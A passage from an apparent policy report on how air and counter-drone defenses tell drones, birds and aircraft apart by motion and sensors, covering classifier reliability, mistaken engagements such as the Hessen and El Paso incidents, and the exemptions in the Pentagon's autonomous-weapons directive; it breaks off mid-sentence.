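Fogarty wanted both better identification and a simple test of motion. He considered visual identification the only positive way to tell a friendly or commercial aircraft from a hostile one, but there weren't enough American fighters to provide it continuously. He therefore proposed telling Iran that American ships would presume aircraft crossing the Gulf to or from its airspace to be harmless only if they flew above 25,000 feet (7,600 meters). Helicopters and small planes that announced themselves by radio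 would be exempt. Flight 655 had clearance to climb to only 14,000 feet, so Fogarty also wanted airliners to climb higher over land before they crossed the water. Crist rejected the message because international aviation channels were already handling the matter.

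## Small drones: motion that resembles birds and light aircraft

Fogarty's proposed height test relied on a difference in how airliners and attackers usually fly. Small drones and birds don't differ as clearly in how they fly. Quadcopters, small drones with four rotors, fly at the speeds of birds. One-way attack drones, which crash into a target and explode, fly like light aircraft. A computer that checks only speed and heading can't reliably recognize either kind of drone.

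### Overlapping speeds and echoes

Birds and small drones both fly low, move slowly and reflect little radar, according to *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats* (2022). *Drone Detection and Tracking in Real-Time by Fusion of Different Sensing Modalities* (2022) gives a radar cross-section of 0.02 square meters for one quadcopter and cites research that found similar values for birds. The table adds the US Navy handbook's value for a missile and a common textbook value for a light aircraft. Its speeds are round figures for typical flight.

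| Object | Speed | Radar cross-section |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | Up to 30 m/s | Similar to a small quadcopter's |
| Small quadcopter | 0 to 20 m/s | 0.02 m² |
| Light aircraft | 30 to 70 m/s | About 1 m² |
| Propeller-driven attack drone | 40 to 60 m/s | Uncertain |
| Subsonic anti-ship missile | About 290 m/s | 0.5 m² |

A quadcopter is similar to a bird in speed and radar echo strength, and an attack drone flies about as fast as a light aircraft. All four are far slower than a missile, so a minimum speed set for detecting missiles excludes them all.

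A hovering quadcopter is hard to recognize as a threat by its motion, even though few birds stay in one place for a minute. Its closing speed is zero, so it fails the first of Phalanx's three questions, and its time to impact can't be calculated. It also has hardly any Doppler shift to separate it from the ground. *Drone Detection and Tracking in Real-Time by Fusion of Different Sensing Modalities* notes that radars for detecting aircraft often deliberately suppress echoes from small, slow, low-flying objects. Because a quadcopter can stop or turn around at any moment, its present path is poor evidence of where it will go.

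A weak echo also shortens the range at which radar can detect a drone. A radar that first detects a missile at 18.5 kilometers would first detect the quadcopter at about 8.3 kilometers, by the fourth-power rule for echo strength and range. But a quadcopter flying at 15 meters per second needs more than nine minutes to cover that distance. Even if trees and buildings hide it until it is 1 kilometer away, the crew has 67 seconds before it arrives.

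The short-warning-time explanation is therefore much weaker for a single drone than for a missile or a rocket, but it becomes stronger when many drones arrive together. If 20 quadcopters appear at 1 kilometer, an operator handling them one by one has a little over three seconds for each.

### Lowering the minimum speed

A crew that wants its weapon to engage drones automatically can lower the minimum speed, but slower harmless objects will then qualify too. Suppose that in one day a base's radar tracks these objects heading toward it:

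- 4 attack drones at 50 meters per second
- 6 quadcopters at 15 meters per second
- 10 friendly jets at more than 150 meters per second
- 30 light aircraft and helicopters at 45 to 80 meters per second
- 1,000 birds, of which 800 fly faster than 10 meters per second

The numbers are invented, and the only other condition is that the object is approaching.

| Minimum speed | Drones that qualify | Harmless objects that qualify |
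|---|---|---|
| 150 m/s | 0 of 10 | 10 jets |
| 40 m/s | 4 of 10 | 10 jets, 30 light aircraft and helicopters |
| 10 m/s | 10 of 10 | 10 jets, 30 light aircraft and helicopters, 800 birds |

At the lowest limit, 840 of the 850 qualifying objects are harmless. The same rarity of threats among many harmless objects misled Patriot crews. A maximum speed of 100 meters per second would exclude the jets but none of the light aircraft, helicopters or birds.

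The number of harmless objects is a poor measure of the danger, however. Lowering the limit from 150 to 40 meters per second adds only 30, but all of them have people aboard. Lowering it again to 10 adds 800 birds. Shooting at birds wastes ammunition and may endanger people under the line of fire, but it can't kill a crew. An army concerned mainly with limiting harm might therefore accept automatic fire at very slow, very small objects before accepting it at anything that moves like a light aircraft, even though birds would cause far more false alarms.

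### What rotors, cameras and radios add

Designers of counter-drone systems look for evidence beyond speed and path, such as micro-Doppler, the pattern that moving parts like rotors or wings add to the radar echo. The ordinary Doppler formula gives the size of the shift, using the speed of the moving part instead of the speed of the whole object.

Suppose a quadcopter's blade is 12 centimeters long and turns 100 times a second, so its tip moves at about 75 meters per second. A 10-gigahertz radar looking at the rotor from the side would record frequency shifts of up to 5,000 hertz in each direction. The drone's approach at 15 meters per second adds a steady shift of only 1,000 hertz. *Assessing the Reliability of Micro-Doppler Spectrogram Classification from the DIAT-μSAT JPEG Archive* explains that the number of blades and rotors affects how the pattern repeats, and that flapping wings produce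 a different pattern from rigid rotors.

In the radar signals that *Modular Performance Analysis of a Cascaded TDM-MIMO FMCW Radar* analyzes, a bird beats its wings four times in half a second, while the rotors of every drone go through at least 80 cycles. A classifier recognized about 95 percent of the birds when the signal was 100 times as strong as the noise, and 99 percent when it was about 300 times as strong. It was much worse at telling three kinds of drone apart, leveling off at about 63 percent. It most often confused small quadcopters with fixed-wing drones, a category that includes most one-way attack drones.

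In the invented day above, a classifier that rejected 95 percent of the 800 birds would still misclassify 40 as drones, four times the number of real drones. At 99 percent, it would misclassify eight.

Those accuracies are hard to reach at long range. Plastic propellers return an echo roughly 100 to 300 times (20 to 25 decibels) weaker than the drone's body. Because of the fourth-power rule, the drone has to be about three or four times closer before its blades return as strong an echo as its body did. A radar that detects the body at 8.3 kilometers might not detect the blades until 2.0 to 2.6 kilometers, unless it can observe for longer. Birds can be hard to recognize too, because a gliding bird has no wingbeat to measure.

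Cameras can show an object's shape only when it is close enough. With a 10-degree field of view and an image 1,920 pixels across, a drone 35 centimeters wide covers about four pixels at 1 kilometer, which makes it hard to tell rotors from wings.

Radio receivers can detect the link between a drone and its operator, and microphones can pick up the sound of its rotors. Radio detection fails if the drone flies a preset route in radio silence. Microphones still work in that case, but only at short range.

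Microphones that listen for drones all day need a low false-alarm rate. *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation* (2026) divides recordings into one-second pieces and counts how many drone sounds its software detects when false alarms are allowed in 1 or 5 percent of the background pieces. A day has 86,400 seconds, so even the 1 percent setting would produce 864 false alarms a day if each false detection set off an alarm.

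All these sensors help identify an object as a drone, but they seldom show whether it belongs to an enemy, because friendly forces, smugglers and hobbyists may fly the same model.

### Classifiers trained on examples

Engineers often use a learned classifier to combine this evidence. They give a program thousands of labeled examples instead of writing down the criteria, and it adjusts its internal settings until its answers match the labels. Its accuracy on similar examples may be very high, but a military user needs to know how it will perform in a new place, on drones and birds that weren't among the examples.

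In the study closest to recognition by motion, *Distinguishing a Drone from Birds Based on Trajectory Movement and Deep Learning*, Nesteruk, Nikitin and colleagues (2026) used only flight paths to tell drones from birds. They simulated a camera watching quadcopters, fixed-wing drones and birds too far away to show any detail, and trained a neural network on each object's changing position and apparent size. Drones tend to fly smoothly, while birds turn more sharply and vary their speed. The network separated the two reliably on simulated test flights.

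This result suggests that motion may still be useful when speed is not. But the network learned from the researchers' own flight equations, so its performance may partly reflect their assumptions about how birds fly. They didn't test it on real birds or at a real site. The method also has to track an object long enough to measure how it turns, which uses up some of the warning time.

Luo, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *AirGuard*, used radar echoes instead. They simulated drones and birds as clouds of reflecting points, with turning rotors and flapping wings, and produced 237,600 images of micro-Doppler patterns and of how the echo varied along the object's length. They report that the method was effective in simulation. But they used only simulated echoes, so the results don't show how the network would perform at a real base.

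In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), researchers trained the same kind of detector on one collection of real infrared video, then tested it on collections from other sources. They scored it from 0 to 1, where 1 means it found every drone without false detections. On three of the collections, detectors scored 0.685 to 0.747 when the training and test videos came from the same collection. Detectors trained on grayscale collections scored below 0.095 on another collection, LRDDv3.

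Detectors didn't always do worse on new data, though. A detector trained on LRDDv3 scored 0.746 and 0.764 on two other collections, better than detectors trained on those collections. The variety of the training examples may matter more than whether they come from the same source as the test data. The researchers also noticed that the detectors consistently mistook aircraft for drones, which is a worse error for an automatic weapon than mistaking a bird for a drone.

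Published accuracies may also be too high because of how researchers divide their data. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) examines classifiers that identify drones by their radio signals. Researchers typically cut a few long recordings into many short pieces, then assign the pieces at random to training and testing. Pieces of the same recording end up in both groups, so a classifier can succeed by recognizing the recording's background instead of the drone. A detector advertised as 99 percent accurate could then do little better than chance in a new environment. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing on whole recordings that were kept out of the training data.

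Accuracy also depends on how many classes a method has to choose from. *Securing the Skies* (2025), a survey of the field, lists one method that was right 99.7 percent of the time with two classes and 46.8 percent of the time with ten.

### Trusting a speed limit and trusting a classifier

An officer can read a minimum speed of 150 meters per second and know what it excludes. A technician can check it with simulated tracks at 149 and 151 meters per second. If the radar measures speed correctly, the weapon won't fire automatically at a slower object anywhere. The limit may still be badly chosen, but people can see that and argue about it, as the British inquiry did when it found Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles too broad.

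A learned classifier may have millions of internal settings, and reading them wouldn't tell the officer which birds it will mistake for drones. Trust has to come mainly from tests. If a classifier makes no mistakes on *n* independent bird tracks, a standard rule of thumb gives an upper limit for its true error rate, with 95 percent confidence:

Highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 / n

Even if a system classifies 3,000 bird tracks without a mistake, its true error rate could still be 1 in 1,000. With 800 birds a day, that would mean almost one false target a day. The calculation assumes that the birds at the new base resemble the ones in the test, and the studies above give good reason to doubt such assumptions.

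A clear rule can still be inaccurate. A minimum speed of 10 meters per second, for example, lets 800 birds through. A classifier could reject most of them, so a sensible design might require an object to satisfy both the written limits and the classifier before the weapon fires. The classifier could then only prevent shots that the written limits would have allowed. As a result, the weapon would fail to fire at some drones, and a classifier that tends to mistake aircraft for drones would do little to protect people in light aircraft.

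### The Hessen and the Reaper

On the evening of February 26, 2024, the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at an American drone over the Red Sea, and both missed. The ship had arrived days earlier to help protect merchant shipping from Houthi attacks.

A German navy spokesperson told Task & Purpose that the ship had detected the drone on radar but couldn't identify it (*German warship accidentally fires at U.S. drone over Red Sea*). TWZ's *German Frigate Mistakenly Fires On MQ-9, Downs Two Houthi Drones* reports that the target was an MQ-9 Reaper, a large propeller-driven drone, with its IFF transponder off. It was reportedly on a separate counterterrorism mission. German officials said the drone belonged to an ally but hadn't confirmed its type when DW's *Red Sea crisis* (2024) appeared the following month.

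According to DW, the crew received no IFF signal from the drone, asked allies whether it was theirs and, when nobody claimed it, judged it hostile. TWZ reports that efforts to clarify its identity with American forces had failed. DW notes that the United States also had military operations in the region that were separate from the American-led mission to protect shipping, so the crew may not have reached whoever was flying the drone.

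People made this mistake, and they had time to consult others first. The head of the German navy called the engagement "textbook", which suggests that the mistake came more from the procedure than from the crew. Under the procedure, a drone counted as hostile if nobody claimed it, so its accuracy depended on asking everyone who might own the drone.

Motion probably couldn't have settled the question. A Reaper cruises at about 100 meters per second, which is faster than most one-way attack drones but within the speed range of other propeller aircraft. Public accounts don't include its speed or height that evening. The error did little harm because the frigate missed, which the German armed forces blamed on a technical fault aboard the ship. A hit would have destroyed an expensive aircraft without killing a pilot.

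The next evening, the Hessen shot down two Houthi drones within 20 minutes of each other, one with its gun and one with a short-range missile. One of the frigate's first three targets was friendly, though three targets are too few to estimate an error rate.

### A balloon near El Paso

In February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection staff fired a military laser at an object near Fort Bliss, an Army base beside El Paso, Texas, because they thought it was a Mexican cartel's drone. NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026) cites an unnamed US official who said that they shot the object down and that it appeared to have been a metallic party balloon. ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026) cites two sources with direct knowledge of the shot, one of whom said the object was a balloon.

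The target was probably a balloon, but officials have not confirmed this. The Trump administration said that cartel drones had entered American airspace and that the military had disabled them, but offered no evidence. The Associated Press later reported in *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) that the laser didn't hit any target. TWZ, citing Reuters, identifies the weapon as LOCUST, a laser made by AeroVironment.

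Speed alone can't always distinguish a drifting balloon from a small drone. A balloon moves with the wind, so in a breeze of 8 meters per second it travels as fast as a slow quadcopter, and its metallic coating can return a strong radar echo. But it has no rotors, and micro-Doppler might have revealed that difference if the operators had a suitable radar and the object was close enough. No public account describes what their sensors showed.

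The shot also caused a dispute about safety. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had not received notice of it, closed the airspace around El Paso on the night of February 10. The closure was supposed to last ten days but ended after about eight hours. Medical flights had to divert to other airports. A laser beam that misses keeps going, unlike an explosive round that destroys itself, and may dazzle a pilot far behind the target.

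About two weeks later, the military used a laser to shoot down a Customs and Border Protection drone near Fort Hancock, also in Texas. The agencies described it as "seemingly threatening" and said it had been flying in military airspace. Even a perfect classifier for telling drones from birds and balloons would not have prevented this error, because the object was a drone and the operators needed to know who owned it.

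Telling who owns a drone is a serious problem on that border because drones are common there. Officials counted more than 27,000 within 500 meters of it in the last six months of 2024, or about 148 a day. Most weren't about to attack anyone. Criminal groups use drones nearly every day to carry drugs and watch border agents, according to a Homeland Security official quoted by ABC News.

In a March 2026 letter, Senator Tammy Duckworth asked three inspectors general to investigate both incidents (reproduced in Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, *Duckworth Demands Joint Investigation into Trump Administration's Failures*, 2026). In April, the FAA (2026) announced that it and the military had assessed the laser and found no undue risk to passenger aircraft. That finding concerns what the beam might do to an airplane, not whether operators can recognize what they are aiming at.

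### Which counter-drone weapons need approval

No public list shows which counter-drone weapons now in service may fire without per-target approval. The published evidence about individual weapons is uneven.

| Weapon | Can it fire by itself? | Who approves shots at drones? |
|---|---|---|
| Trophy | Yes, at rockets and missiles | Not public, though Rafael has upgraded it against drones |
| Phalanx, Block 1B | Yes, in automatic mode | Operators can identify slow targets by camera first |
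| Centurion | Yes, but crews approved shots at mortar rounds | Not public |
| Hessen's long-range missiles | Not stated in accounts of the incident | The crew decided to fire at the Reaper |
| Laser near El Paso | Not stated in accounts of the incident | Border agency staff decided to fire, according to press reports |

Even if an automatic mode works against drones, an army might not let crews use it against them. The Hessen and Texas incidents don't prove that approval is always necessary, because reported accidents are a small and unusual sample of all shots at drones.

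Within the United States, military policy leaves much of the decision to local commanders. In December 2025, the Secretary of Defense replaced about ten older memos with a single policy on drones over military sites. The Pentagon's fact sheet *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* explains that the department deliberately avoided "overly prescriptive engagement criteria". Commanders are to consider the "totality of circumstances", and a threat may include unauthorized surveillance.

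The fact sheet neither requires a person to approve each shot nor permits automatic fire. But these criteria would be hard to turn into an automatic rule, because a computer can decide less from motion when a threat is defined more broadly. Radar can measure whether a drone is approaching at 15 meters per second, but not whether its operator is spying or filming scenery. That judgment depends on circumstances a commander may know, such as a recent series of flights over the same hangar.

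### Delay as a "risk of inaction"

In a memo dated November 5, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction". They must also report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes the memo as an update of one from late September.

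The rest of the policy makes it unlikely that the phrase requires an officer who hesitates to shoot to explain the hesitation. The September version targeted delays in buying and installing equipment, such as slow safety reviews and permission to use radio frequencies, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), which carries the Pentagon's summary of that version, adds that a unit may complain to the Secretary's office if an authority doesn't act within 30 days. Legal reviews should generally take ten days. Both deadlines are too long to help a crew with a drone one minute away.

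The summary also states that the September memo doesn't change existing policies on operational use. The changes Vincent reports in the November copy concern which lawyers handle the reviews, not when anyone may fire. So the memo very probably leaves approval of individual shots as it was.

It may still affect how reliable those shots are. The September version bars the armed services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. A weapon's fixed speed limit excludes the same speeds at every base, whatever the local traffic. A learned classifier may perform much worse at a new base with the same software, so its safety there depends partly on whether reviewers count the new surroundings as a material change.

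## The American directive: what the written exception for defensive weapons requires

Counter-drone weapons also come under an older American policy, Directive 3000.09, which covers most weapons that can select their own targets. Senior officials must approve new ones before the military develops or fields them. Some defensive weapons are exempt from this approval, and the conditions for the exemption show the Pentagon's written reasons for accepting automatic fire.

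The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) appeared 32 years after Phalanx entered service. The revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), kept most of the policy. Aegis and Patriot also had automatic modes long before 2012. The exemption fits these older weapons so well that its drafters probably had them in mind. The directive is therefore better evidence of how the department justifies automatic fire than of why the Navy and Army first accepted it.

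### What counts as selecting a target

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and fire at targets without further input from an operator. The definition includes weapons that an operator can override, so Phalanx in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon even when a sailor is ready to stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank objects, but it fires only at individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

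In the 2023 version, a specific group means something like a particular flight of enemy aircraft, not a general class or type of target. An Aegis captain who activates a rule against anything low, fast and headed for the ship has chosen a class of objects. By the directive's definition, the computer still selects the target, however carefully the captain thought about the rule beforehand.

The boundary can be hard to apply. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade sending a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks. If the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones may search for them one by one. This problem rarely arises with incoming missiles, because nobody selects them in advance when the defense is in automatic mode.

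Operators can also keep more control than a weapon's design requires. Anduril's Altius drone can find and track targets by itself, but Just Security reports that the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Army crews also approved Centurion's shots at mortar rounds. But keeping a person involved in practice doesn't determine whether a weapon needs senior approval. Under the 2023 directive, a weapon with both an automatic mode and a mode that leaves the decision to an operator needs that approval unless its automatic mode qualifies for an exemption.

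### The senior review

The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve it before fielding.

The officials have to verify, among other things, that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must also complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intends. If it can't, it must stop or get an operator's input. The officials also look at the weapon's legality, its protection against tampering and the plans for testing it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

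The directive doesn't ban any type of weapon. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw its revision, emphasized this to reporters when the revised version came out, according to Breaking Defense. An exempt weapon skips the senior review, but it still needs ordinary approval, testing and a legal review. Officials must also document why it is exempt.

### How the exemption changed

The table compares the conditions for exempting weapons that can fire automatically with lethal force. A platform here is a ship, vehicle or aircraft.

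| Condition | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | An operator can intervene and end an engagement | The same |
| Target | Anything except people | Materiel, meaning equipment |
| Purpose | Local defense of crewed installations, or of crewed platforms by weapons on board | Also allows networked defense by weapons located elsewhere, and defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Urgency | The attack is "time-critical or saturation" | The same, except when the weapon defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels |

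The urgency condition covers time-critical attacks and saturation attacks. An attack by a single supersonic missile is time-critical because the missile may arrive before anyone can consider it. A saturation attack has too many targets for the crew to handle, even if they could easily deal with any one of them. Captain Galluch gave saturation as the reason for using automatic fire on Aegis. Neither version of the directive gives a number of seconds or targets, so officials have to decide whether, for example, one quadcopter a minute away is urgent enough.

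The 2023 version omits the urgency condition for uncrewed vehicles. A gun on a robotic boat, which has no crew to protect, could apparently qualify even against a drone slow enough to give an operator plenty of time to approve the shot. This counts against the view that armed forces accept automatic fire only because people are too slow. The drafters may have been thinking of one person supervising several vehicles over an unreliable radio link, but the directive gives no reason for the difference.

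Horowitz called the 2023 revision "not a major policy change", while the analyst Zachary Kallenborn thought the additions made it easier to develop an armed robot dog, as long as the robot's self-defense weapon targeted equipment (Breaking Defense). The main policy did survive, as Horowitz said, but the additions Kallenborn described extended the exemption, which in 2012 had covered only the defense of installations and platforms with people in them.

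The change from "anything except people" to "materiel" may not protect aircraft crews, although it looks like a stronger limit on harm. The Pentagon's dictionary, which supplies the definition, uses "materiel" broadly for military equipment, which includes a fighter jet whether or not it has a pilot. The 2012 wording had much the same gap, since a weapon that selects an aircraft isn't selecting a person as its target. The exemption therefore keeps automatic weapons from aiming at soldiers on foot, but on a plain reading it allows targets with people aboard.

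Networked defense allows a weapon to protect a base from another location. It may also cover a destroyer defending a nearby aircraft carrier, which was harder to fit under the 2012 phrase "onboard defense". The defense must still be local when it protects people, but the directive doesn't specify a distance.

The exception always requires supervision. The operator must be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon malfunctions. A tank's active protection system, the most urgent case, can finish its shot before anyone reacts. It could meet this definition only if the department considers the damage from one mistaken shot acceptable and the crew can prevent the next. Even when a person has a few seconds to intervene, as in the Patriot shootdown of Nathan White's jet, they may fail to prevent a mistaken shot.

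### No condition about motion

Neither version makes speed, trajectory, any other signature or controlled airspace a condition for the exemption. In the 2012 text, "signature" refers only to the official's signature on the document.

The simplified examples below show what difference this makes. In each, the weapon can fire by itself and the department hasn't approved anything like it before.

| Weapon | Defensive? | Urgent attack? | Targets equipment? | Can an operator stop it? | Senior review? |
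|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that recognizes missiles by motion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same gun without an override | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Base gun that recognizes a drone swarm by camera | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Base gun that shoots at people on foot | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Drone that searches for enemy radars | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Without the override, the ship's gun would recognize missiles just as well but would lose its exemption. The base gun keeps its exemption even though it relies on a camera and perhaps a learned classifier. So under the directive, distinctive motion is neither sufficient nor necessary for the exemption.

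Israel's Harpy drone has been able to detect and attack radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s, according to Just Security. A military radar's transmissions can be at least as distinctive as a missile's flight path. But a drone that searches for radars is not defending a base or ship against an urgent attack, so an American one that selected its own targets would need the senior review.

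This is fairly strong evidence about the department's stated reasons, but weaker evidence about what engineers and commanders rely on. The directive covers weapons on land, at sea and in the air, and a general policy is unlikely to list speed limits for each of them. The limits for a particular gun belong in its technical requirements and engagement rules. The drafters may also have assumed that a weapon built to stop urgent attacks could recognize them.

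### Where recognition enters indirectly

The directive may require confidence in recognition through its testing rules, which also apply to exempt weapons. Testing must be realistic, include an enemy who adapts, and check for unanticipated behavior. The 2012 version required these measures to "ensure" that weapons work as expected, while the 2023 version requires only "sufficient confidence" that they will.

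A gun that regularly mistook jets for missiles would presumably fail such tests if the testers flew jets near it. The directive doesn't require them to do that, and no published account of the Phalanx trials describes a test with jets.

The directive also requires technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can understand and audit. This requirement doesn't mention motion criteria, but a simple one, such as a fixed speed limit, meets it more easily than a learned classifier does.

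The 2023 version adds a definition of what it means to minimize failures. Officials must reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". They don't have to reach the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing. The definition gives no acceptable error rate, but it does allow officials to weigh the number of mistakes against the harm each one does:

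Expected deaths per year = mistaken shots per year × average deaths per mistaken shot

Suppose a base gun fires at 50 birds a year, and each shot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing one person on the ground. That is 0.005 expected deaths a year. Suppose a ship's gun fires at a friendly two-seat jet once in 20 years and kills one of the two crew members on average. That is 0.05 expected deaths a year. The base gun makes a thousand times as many mistakes but causes a tenth as many deaths. An official who considered only how well each gun recognizes targets would prefer the ship's gun, but the base gun might be easier to accept under the directive's definition.

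The clause most relevant to recognition is in the senior review. It requires officials to verify before development that the weapon's design and planned use, including its "target selection and engagement logic", account for risks to non-targets. The 2012 review had no such clause. Defensive weapons exempt from the senior review don't have to pass this check, but the general rules on testing and failures still apply to them.

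The department may exempt defensive weapons because it already trusts them to recognize their targets, or because it relies on urgency, supervision and a restriction to equipment targets to keep the danger low. The directive doesn't settle which is right, but the exemption lists only the second set of reasons.

The directive also requires the services to watch for changes in the operating environment that call for more testing, because a weapon's reliability depends on its surroundings. If such a rule had applied to Patriot before 2003, the move into airspace full of returning coalition jets would have been an obvious reason to retest its missile criteria.

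### The update ordered in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to issue it, until September 3. The department must also review the directive every year because AI is changing so quickly, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* also notes.

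No new text appears to have become public by early December 2026. In *Winning by the Rules*, Wood and Hamilton (2026) still described the existing senior review as current on September 23, nearly three weeks after the deadline. That doesn't rule out a later or unpublished update. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex on sensitive issues, so some of the new guidance may stay secret.

The memorandum doesn't address missile defenses or specify what should happen to the exemption. It calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer unnecessary barriers, but also for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable. It defines reliability as performing without failure under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including conditions outside those intended. A radar that recognizes ballistic missiles perfectly in a test might be reliable in this sense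 but not robust enough to use when many friendly jets are in the air.

Learned classifiers are hard to approve quickly and still test thoroughly. Wood and Hamilton explain that a supplier may be able to retrain a model on new data from a war faster than the military can test the previous version. Small changes to the training data can also alter a model's behavior in ways that are hard to understand. Wood and Hamilton want legal and operational advisers to work inside defense companies during development, so that review begins before the weapon is finished. Testing would still be necessary, and the proposal would do little for weapons without learned components.

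Pete Hegseth also cited urgency in his November memo on counter-drone weapons, writing that protection against drones "will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions", as Vincent reports. But the memo is about slow paperwork, whereas the directive's "time-critical" attacks unfold in seconds. A threat can be urgent in Hegseth's sense and still leave an operator enough time to approve each shot.

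In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would put the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would require autonomous weapons to allow supervision, give people a way to end an engagement, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would leave the choice of recognition method open. The administration's budget request would cut funding by two-thirds for the Pentagon's test office, which would have to check these weapons.

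### Reasons other official bodies give

The United States has chosen not to set a fixed standard for human judgment. In a 2016 statement to the United Nations, it explained that the right level depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. Just Security lists other factors, including the weapon's function, the time available and the ways the weapon might fail. On this view, a crew under missile attack in open ocean might properly leave more to the computer than the same crew near an airport.

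The Netherlands has used both Patriot and Goalkeeper, a naval gun similar to Phalanx. Two councils that advise its government put more weight on whether anyone can stop the weapon. *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Need for Meaningful Human Control* (2015), by the Advisory Council on International Affairs and the Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law, defines an autonomous weapon as one that attacks targets matching preset criteria and that nobody can stop once the attack has begun. A gun with a working override is therefore not autonomous under this definition, while the American directive would call the same gun autonomous and then exempt it.

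The Dutch councils also consider the decisions people make before an attack, such as where to use a weapon and against what. This "wider loop" of human control resembles the planning on an Aegis ship. It depends on predictability, because a commander can take responsibility for a weapon's targets in advance only by knowing roughly what it will do. Recognizing targets by their motion can help make a weapon predictable, but so can using it over an empty stretch of sea.

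The International Committee of the Red Cross emphasizes predictability most. In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, it calls for a ban on those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on those that target people. For the rest, it recommends effective supervision and limits on the type of target, the duration and area of use, and the presence of civilians. It suggests restricting targets to objects that are "military objectives by nature".

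An incoming missile easily meets this restriction. An airliner doesn't, but a friendly fighter jet does, so the limit on targets would not by itself have protected the Tornado or the Gettysburg's F/A-18s. The committee's approach combines several limits, each of which may prevent mistakes that the others would not.

The Red Cross comes closest to treating recognition as a reason to accept a weapon, because users can't predict what it will hit unless they know what it will mistake for a target. But predictability depends on the weapon's surroundings as well as on how distinctively its targets move. Crude speed limits can be enough to make a weapon predictable in airspace without aircraft, though even one with excellent criteria can surprise its crew beside a busy runway.

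### Critics of the precedent

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have generally worried less about these older defenses than about new weapons that might search a wide area for people or vehicles. PAX, a Dutch peace organization, has concentrated on the growing autonomy of drones, robots and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before attacking. These priorities are understandable because a gun like Phalanx stays with the ship it protects and normally fires at objects about to hit the ship, so its users know much more about the time, place and target of an attack.

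These limits on use can explain why these defensive weapons cause less concern, without giving motion any special role. If someone mounted Phalanx's software on a drone and sent it over a city to shoot at anything fast, it would apply the same three tests of motion, but the place, the number of harmless objects and the consequences of a mistake would differ.

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) that people have been too comfortable with air defenses. They studied the automated functions of many systems and several disastrous shootdowns, including Iran Air Flight 655 and the aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003. As militaries automated more of the work, operators became supervisors who step in mainly under great pressure, often with little understanding of how the computer produced its result. They argue that decades of this practice made minimal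 human control seem normal and acceptable, even though states never openly agreed that it was enough.

In this account, operators have meaningful control only if they understand how the system selects targets, know enough about the surrounding situation, and can question the computer's output. A person who presses a button without meeting these conditions has only nominal control, so the argument applies to per-target approval as well as to automatic modes.

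The Tornado shootdown fits this argument well, because the crew relied on the computer's classification when they approved the shot. Flight 655 is a weaker example of too much trust in computers, because the crew believed people's reports over the correct data from Aegis. It still supports the broader point that giving a person formal authority over a shot doesn't guarantee sound judgment.

The directive's history gives some support to the claim about normalization. The department wrote an exemption that matched weapons it had already used for decades, then widened it in 2023 to include networked weapons and uncrewed vehicles. But institutions also keep practices because they work, so this sequence alone doesn't show that the department lowered its standards.

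### What the long record can support

Defenders of the exemption can reply, with some justification, that supervised air defenses have worked for decades and that their known mistakes are rare. In 2003, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and Iron Dome has intercepted thousands of rockets and other threats. No published account reviewed in the earlier cases describes Phalanx shooting down a crewed aircraft without a person's order.

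But crews of Phalanx, Centurion and Aegis have often kept the decision to fire for themselves, so these systems have spent less time in automatic mode than in service. When a person approves each target or the gun is switched off, we can't use the absence of mistaken automatic fire to judge how well the computer chooses targets. We also can't learn from successful interceptions how it treats harmless aircraft.

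The useful figure would be the number of hours that weapons have spent in automatic mode with harmless aircraft nearby. If they never fired by mistake in that time, the rule of thumb for error-free tests gives an upper limit with 95 percent confidence:

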